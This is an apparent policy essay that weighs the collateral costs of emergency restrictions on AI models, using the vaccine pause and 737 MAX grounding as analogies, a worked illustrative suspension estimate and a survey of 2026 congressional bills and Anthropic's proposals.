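| Age | Intensive care admissions prevented | Serious harms from the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
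| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

For people in their sixties, the benefit was about 70 times the harm, while for people in their twenties, the harm was slightly larger than the benefit. Britain did not pause the vaccine, but in April it began offering people under 30 a different one.

"Low" meant different things in the two comparisons. The copy of the chart in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Weighing up the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2025) defines it as 2 infections per 10,000 people per day, or about 600 per 100,000 per month, which is higher than the European agency's medium level. The two groups may have counted infections differently, but comparing their "low" charts directly would have been misleading.

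### How long a pause could last

These comparisons weigh vaccination against no vaccination, but a pause only delays vaccination. The break-even point for a pause is the number of days it can last before the delay causes as many deaths as the clots would have.

At the March infection rate, about 134 people in a million caught the virus each day, and an 80 percent effective vaccine would have protected 107 of them. Epidemiologists had estimated by then that COVID-19 killed about 1.4 percent of infected people at age 65, 0.4 percent at 55 and 0.01 percent at 25. Among a million people aged 65, each day without protection therefore led to about 1.5 additional deaths.

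In mid-March, a pessimistic official could have blamed the vaccine for every suspected clot and assumed every clot was fatal, which would have meant six deaths per million people vaccinated. The April estimate was one death per million.

| Age | Lives lost per day of delay, per million people | Break-even length of a pause at 6 clot deaths per million | Break-even length at 1 clot death per million |
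|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 1.5 | 4 days | Less than 1 day |
| 55 | 0.43 | 14 days | 2 days |
| 25 | 0.01 | About 18 months | About 3 months |

The table favors the pause by assuming that none of these people ever develop a clot, even after vaccinations resume, and by leaving out anyone they might infect. On the other hand, it uses one clot risk for all ages, although the British figures suggest that the risk was higher for the young.

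Whether pausing the vaccine was justified depended on people's age, and officials knew how sharply the COVID-19 death rate rose with age. A pause for people in their twenties did almost no harm, but a pause of more than a few days for people in their sixties probably caused more deaths than it could prevent. Officials could have paused the vaccine only for younger people while the agency investigated. Several countries later adopted such age limits.

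### Estimates of deaths from the delay

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) estimated how many deaths a pause in vaccination would cause in Italy and France, while the episode was still going on. They used a standard epidemic model, which divides the population into people who can catch the virus, people who are infected but not yet infectious, people who are infectious, and people who are immune. Each day the model moves some people from one group to the next, and 100,000 vaccinations move some people directly into the immune group. They ran the model 1,000 times with random variations, with and without a pause, and counted deaths over 500 days.

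| | Italy | France |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths from a 3-day pause | 260 | 130 |
| Extra deaths from a 7-day pause | 790 | 160 |
| Extra deaths from a 14-day pause | 1,700 | 430 |
| Extra deaths from never resuming | 9,000 | 1,200 |
| Deaths from clots over 500 days, if every clot is fatal | 280 | 300 |

Italy fares worse because each infected person there passed the virus to more people. A missed vaccination matters more when the virus spreads faster, because the unvaccinated person can start a longer chain of infections. The model suggests that countries could have halved the deaths by vaccinating at double speed for as many days as the pause lasted.

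The actual pauses in both countries lasted about four days, and the model probably overestimates the harm they did. In the model, AstraZeneca's is the only vaccine, so a pause stops all vaccinations, whereas Italy and France kept using other vaccines. The model also leaves out age and implies that about 4 percent of infections are fatal, which is high. Faranda and his colleagues present their results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

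Their comparison with clots, however, is too favorable to the pause because it compares deaths from a few days of delay with deaths from 500 days of clots. At their worst-case rate of 0.6 deaths a day, a three-day pause would have prevented about two deaths from clots. If the delay in Italy caused only a tenth of the deaths they estimated, it still caused 26.

Later data confirmed that the vaccine saved many more people than it harmed. Gonzalez Dorta, Verbeeck and colleagues (2025), in *Utilising the Benefit Risk Assessment of Vaccines (BRAVE) toolkit*, estimated that by the end of 2021 every 100,000 doses had prevented 261 deaths and 184 intensive care admissions. The benefits exceeded the clot risk at every age, even among people in their twenties. The British chart probably differs partly because it covers only sixteen weeks, while the study covers about a year, including later waves of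 infection.

The European Medicines Agency funded the study and employs several of its authors, so the agency was partly assessing its own advice. The study also compares the vaccine only with no vaccine. An age limit could still have been sensible for young people who could get a different vaccine a few weeks later.

### Public trust

Suspending a vaccine could lead to more deaths in the long run if it frightened people away from vaccines. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that hesitancy rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the AstraZeneca suspension, compared with the week before. Hesitancy had not been rising beforehand, which makes the suspension a more likely cause, but the increase mostly disappeared after that week.

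*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys in the Netherlands from shortly before the suspension and shortly after vaccinations resumed, with 2,628 responses, and reported no significant changes. If hesitancy rose for a few days and then fell, the second survey could have missed the rise, so the two studies are compatible.

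Neither result separates the effect of the suspension from that of the news about clots, which would have worried people anyway. The suspension may also have reassured some people that regulators took warnings seriously, and an average change near zero could hide these opposite reactions. The studies give little support to the fear that a short, openly explained pause does lasting damage to trust in vaccination generally, though people could still have become more reluctant to take this vaccine.

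### Why the right answers differed

The danger of the product was the hardest input to estimate in both cases, but this uncertainty mattered much more for the plane. Even under the pessimistic assumption about clots, there was little reason to pause the vaccine for older people, whereas under a pessimistic but plausible assumption about pilots, the grounding went from a clear failure to a clear success. An official with time to check only one input should choose one that could reverse the decision, which for the 737 MAX was the share of crews that would fail.

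The plane was also easier to restrict than the vaccine because it had more substitutes. Most passengers could take another flight on a model with a long safety record, so a grounding mainly caused expense and inconvenience. Some might have driven instead, as travelers did after September 2001, which is riskier than flying, but other planes could replace much of the lost capacity. Other vaccines were scarce in March 2021, and many people would have had to wait unprotected during a wave of infections. Officials could calculate the danger of waiting from daily case counts, death rates by age and the number of doses they were about to withhold.

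Losing an AI model can resemble either case. Most Fable 5 users were like the airline passengers because they could switch to Opus 4.8. A security team that lost Mythos 5 while attackers were looking for the same flaws was more like a 65-year-old waiting for a vaccine.

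## Making a cost estimate for an AI restriction in three days

A formal impact analysis takes months, but a few people with access to the developer's records could make a rough estimate in three days. If officials fear an attack within hours, they can restrict the model first and use the estimate, once it is ready, to decide whether to continue, narrow or end the restriction.

| Day | Task | Where to look |
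|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the aim and the baseline | Officials who want the restriction, and the developer's own repair plans |
| 1 | List who loses access | The developer's usage records, and its answer to the question of how it would comply |
| 2 | Find each group's next-best tool | Calls to ten or twenty customers and to rival developers |
| 2 | Estimate lost output, displacement and stopped research | Usage records, published studies and the same calls |
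| 3 | Mark what nobody can undo | The customers who expect lasting harm |
| 3 | Compute the break-even risk reduction | The cost estimate and a stated size of the harm |
| 3 | Set a date to re-estimate | The schedule for testing the danger |

On the first day, the team should ask how the developer would comply, because the answer can change the whole list of people affected, as it would have in June 2026.

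### An invented suspension

Suppose the government is considering a 30-day suspension of one frontier model because a new jailbreak might help someone carry out a large cyberattack. Without an order, the developer would keep the model online and take 30 days to repair it. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Professional users | 2 million |
| Time each user works with the model | 10 hours a week |
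| Length of the suspension | 4.3 weeks |
| Value of an hour's work | $60 |
| Productivity gap to the next-best model | 2% |

The users would do 86 million hours of work with the model in that time, worth $5.16 billion. If they produce 2 percent less with the next-best model, they lose about $103 million. Hua estimated a similar drop in finished code for people who lost Fable 5, but could not rule out zero.

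The gap would be much larger if the order also covered rival models, or if users could not switch to one. For example, a hospital may have approved only one model for use with patient records. With a gap of 20 percent, the loss is about $1.03 billion.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range | Lost output |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million to 3 million | $52 million to $155 million |
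| Hours per week | 5 to 15 | $52 million to $155 million |
| Value of an hour | $40 to $90 | $69 million to $155 million |
| Length | 14 to 60 days | $48 million to $206 million |
| Productivity gap | 0.5% to 20% | $26 million to $1.03 billion |

The productivity gap has by far the widest range, so the team should spend most of its second day on it. For example, it could quickly ask a dozen customers to repeat some of last week's tasks with the next-best model and time themselves. Combining all the low values would give a loss of $2 million, and combining all the high ones would give $7 billion. That range is too wide to help with a decision, and it's misleading because the five inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

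The calculation so far leaves out the time people spend switching. With a 2 percent gap, each user loses about 52 minutes over the month, so anyone who needs longer than that to set up another model loses more from switching than from the weaker tool. If switching takes two hours on average, it costs $240 million, more than twice the lost output. Ending the suspension early does not recover this cost. A few days' notice might reduce it, but would also give an attacker time to use the jailbreak.

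For displacement, suppose 5 percent of users, or 100,000 people, move to a tool with weaker protection, and one in a thousand of them has a data leak costing $50,000. That adds $5 million. If one in a hundred has a leak, it adds $50 million, which is still much less than the cost of switching.

With the lower displacement figure, the suspension costs $348 million, leaving out the developer's lost sales, which are largely transfers to rivals.

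### Costs without a price

The estimating team can count lost research time even when it can't put a dollar value on the research. If 200 research teams working on software flaws or medicine had to stop for 4.3 weeks, they would lose 860 team-weeks of work. The estimate should list that figure beside the dollar total, with a short description of what the largest teams are working on.

For each serious loss, the team should also ask whether things would return to normal if access were restored after 30 days. A medical trial can probably run a month longer, but repairing a security flaw after an attacker has used it won't undo the attack, and a foreign customer that signs a three-year contract with another supplier won't return soon. Irreversible losses like these belong at the top of the summary, because a single total would hide them.

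### The break-even risk reduction

The next table gives the break-even reduction in the probability of an attack (cost divided by harm), in percentage points, for three sizes of harm. The last row uses the 20 percent gap but leaves the switching and displacement costs unchanged, so its total cost is probably too low.

| Costs included | Total | Harm of $5 billion | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $500 billion |
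|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost output only, close substitute | $103 million | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| All priced costs, close substitute | $348 million | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| All priced costs, no close substitute | $1.28 billion | 25.5 | 2.6 | 0.26 |

Suppose testers believe that an attack costing $50 billion has a 2 percent chance of happening within the month, and that the suspension would halve that chance. A reduction of one percentage point has an expected benefit of $500 million, which exceeds the suspension's cost only if users have a close substitute.

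Even with a close substitute, the benefit exceeds the priced costs by only $152 million, or about $177,000 for each of the 860 team-weeks. If officials think a week of a research team's work is worth more than that, they should reject the suspension or exempt the researchers. They can make this judgment without agreeing on an exact price for research.

The team should set a date to re-estimate, perhaps the tenth day, and write down beforehand what result would end the suspension. By then most people will have switched, and the remaining 20 days would cost about $72 million. For a harm of $50 billion, continuing would need to reduce the risk by only 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.70 to start. The lower threshold is correct because nobody can recover the time already spent on switching, but it makes every extension look cheap. The new estimate should therefore use what the team has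 learned about the danger and the actual losses, and officials should check especially carefully whether the danger remains.

### Whether such estimates should decide anything

Some people think ordinary costs hardly matter when the danger is catastrophic. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding safety standards and didn't discuss emergency orders, but someone who accepts their view of the danger could reasonably consider $348 million trivial.

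Such a person can use break-even analysis to justify almost any restriction. At $10 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would count as a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the hypothetical suspension would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in 230 million. No test could show that it lowers the risk by that much, or rule out that it raises the risk by as much, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

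Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who led the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012, made a general version of this point in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under a strong precautionary principle, governments should act against possible serious harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein argued that this principle gives no guidance because acting also creates risks. Suspending a model could leave a hospital's software unrepaired, so the principle would forbid both suspending the model and leaving it online.

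Sunstein does not think officials should always follow expected values, though. In *Maximin* (2020), he examined the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considered it a bad rule for most regulation but saw a case for it when the worst outcome is disastrous and nobody can assign it a probability. Even then, he saw a problem when the precaution is very costly or gives up very large gains. An official who wants to apply his exception therefore still needs a cost estimate.

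*Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, takes a similar middle position. It considers prevention more valuable when harm is hard to reverse or arrives too quickly for a later response. But it warns that prevention requires predicting harm, and that preventive rules can easily be too broad for a technology with so many uses. It also points out that waiting initially hurts victims, while developers initially pay to comply with preventive rules and usually pass that cost on to customers. This doesn't describe an emergency suspension well, because customers lose their tool immediately.

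Another objection is that the numbers omit the costs that are hardest to measure. A Cato Institute commentary argues that officials who rush to regulate AI cannot accurately foresee the costs. It cites the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Weeks later, Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, which some agencies considered critical for defending their systems. The label may have kept the government from using the model, and a cost estimate made in March would probably have missed that loss.

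The example is a good reason to include the government's own staff among the people who lose access, but a weaker reason to give up on estimates. The Cato commentary also says the consequences of heavy-handed regulation could be worse than the risks of Mythos, which is itself an estimate without numbers. If the costs are unknowable, nobody can tell whether they are high or low. The example does support choosing narrow measures that end soon, since they limit the damage from whatever officials failed to foresee.

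Companies also have a reason to exaggerate. The developer in the example holds the usage records and wants its model to look indispensable, so it might report 2 million accounts when only 1 million people use the model regularly. The team can ask for daily records instead of a total. It can also ask rival developers how well their models would do the same work. Rivals have the opposite incentive, because they gain customers by presenting their products as perfect substitutes, so the true gap between the models probably lies between what the developer claims and what its rivals claim.

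Officials should also ask the developer in the same meeting how much the model helps defenders and how much it helps attackers, because the two answers can conflict, as Korman said of the June open letter.

### Preparing before the emergency

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) suggest a way to avoid part of the dispute. They argue that some policies would make AI considerably safer without significantly harming innovation, and that governments should adopt these aggressively. In the short term, they say, governments should avoid overregulation while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they may need later.

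Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- AI could plausibly bring a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years.
- Its abilities, risks and benefits are deeply uncertain.
- A technology so important to national security will inevitably come under some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to oversee it takes years.

A standing team for rapid cost estimates would be one such policy. Ten people at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year. The hypothetical suspension costs about $3.4 million a day in lost output alone, so the team would pay for itself in any year it shortened one such suspension by a day.

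Some of the preparation is riskier. Creating an emergency power costs little, but using it can cost a great deal, and governments may use it for reasons other than those it was created for. After the June order, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian group, said the Trump administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic" and worried about what would happen to "politically unfavored actors". Officials deny any such motive, but giving the government more options can create uncertainty for everyone else unless the law specifies when it may use its powers.

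Better technology won't remove the problem either. Other work from LawAI predicts that AI will make it much cheaper to comply with many regulations, since a lot of compliance is paperwork, but it makes an exception for rules that require people to wait. A suspension is such a rule, because people who lose access have to wait for it to return however quickly the paperwork is done.

### Safeguards for an emergency order

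The Atlantic Council's article on the Fable 5 shutdown proposes several limits on future orders. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model, including how severe a flaw must be and how a company can appeal. Before suspending public access, it would have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

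A written finding would have helped estimators in June by showing what the order was for. But requiring "ongoing" harm might force officials to wait for the first attack, since a jailbreak that nobody has used yet has caused no harm. A better test would be whether a serious danger is likely to cause harm before a narrower measure could take effect. The proposed finding would also cover only harm. Adding a page on who would lose access and what they would use instead would require someone to do at least the first half of the three-day procedure.

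Notifying Congress takes little work. It would have given the committees the evidence by June 14, weeks before the July hearing at which Kessler did not describe it. Committees can't lift an order by themselves, but officials may examine their evidence more carefully if they know they must defend it within days.

The 30-day limit would not have shortened the nineteen-day suspension. It would mainly have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks, because the company would have known that the order could not continue indefinitely without new evidence. Thirty days is also long for a danger that someone can test in three, and officials may come to treat the maximum as the normal length. A shorter first period, perhaps seven days, would be better if the law also required testing to begin immediately. In the example, ending the suspension after seven days instead of 30 would avoid about $79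 million in lost output.

The article also proposes dividing the work among agencies. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing group, would judge the danger, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding. That would keep the bureau from being the only judge of the evidence. The article acknowledges a drawback: companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if it can lead to a shutdown.

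The administration could have published its criteria in the voluntary framework that the president had ordered by August 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration still had not released the framework in mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with other governments.

Exemptions for defenders and researchers reduce collateral costs more than any of these procedures. Suppose the exempt groups in the example have 100,000 users, or 5 percent of the total. Exempting them avoids $17 million of the priced costs and saves all 860 team-weeks of research. At $50,000 per team-week, the total saving is about $60 million. The exemption is worthwhile as long as it raises the probability of the $50 billion attack by less than 0.12 percentage points. The main danger is that an attacker steals an exempt account,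 so each exempt organization would need secure logins and a named person responsible for them.

Officials can't vet hundreds of organizations in three days. They would need a standing list, updated a few times a year, that includes foreign partners and the developer's own foreign staff. The list would probably miss small research groups, so the order should also provide a quick way to apply.

### The bills in Congress

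In late 2026, members of Congress were proposing to give the government clearer powers over dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The table adds a fourth bill, which concerns only emergencies.

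| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two House Democrats and one Republican | Commerce secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order to halt a model |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate by Adam Schiff on December 3 | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, revised in November | Government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
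| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House on July 23 | Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies |

None of these bills is law, and any that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January, so the three Democratic-led bills may well return.

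The SAFE AI Act has the emergency power most like the June order. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes the power as "targeted" and says it would apply when models pose "a serious and immediate danger". Because that wording doesn't require ongoing harm, officials could act before anyone is hurt. The announcement promises due process for companies but doesn't cover the costs to their users. The sponsors released the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had said in November that they wanted comments from experts, so they could still add an expiry date or exemptions.

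The MONITOR Act would move most of the decision to before a model's release. Blocking a model then usually costs bystanders less than suspending it later, because nobody has built anything on it yet or has to switch. In the invented example, that would avoid the $240 million in switching costs. But every advanced model would need approval, including the harmless ones, so many small delays could cost more in total than an occasional suspension.

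The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a version in July that called for independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

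One requirement in the AI Kill Switch Act could reduce collateral costs. Developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend, or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), one of the bill's two sponsors. If a developer can already limit a model, officials can ask for that before they ask for a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the emergency power as an order to shut a model down, so the law should require officials to consider the milder steps first.

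Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills they compare would override stronger state laws. A September draft by Senate negotiators would have overridden them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether federal law overrides state law affects collateral costs because California has proposed its own emergency shutdowns. A developer could face federal and state orders with different aims and end dates, and its customers would get the model back only when both had ended.

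### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has tried to influence these laws, and it has an interest in limiting orders like the one it received. In October, Politico published a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers. The bill would limit government action against advanced models to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). Critics complained that it let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable.

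Any threshold for emergency action implies a judgment about how much harm to tolerate, and publishing the threshold at least lets people object to it. The more serious criticism is that this threshold may be too high. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. If so, the draft would make a late response like the one to the 737 MAX more likely.

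On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier of AI. He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit would make a company wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

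A wait like this has different collateral costs from a suspension. Customers keep the tools they already have, but better ones may arrive later. If a 90-day wait delayed the next model by the full 90 days, and that model would have made the 2 million users in the example 2 percent more productive, they would lose about $310 million in output. That is close to the $348 million cost of the 30-day suspension, but none of it comes from sudden switching, and lawmakers would have time for a proper impact analysis. The delay might be much shorter than 90 days, because engineers could keep working with the older model.

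So far the plan has few supporters in Washington. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could have the power to stop a model without the full system of testing that would help it judge when to use that power. The bill's sponsors could fix this by requiring a written finding, a short expiry and a rough cost estimate from the first day, since none of these needs a new agency.
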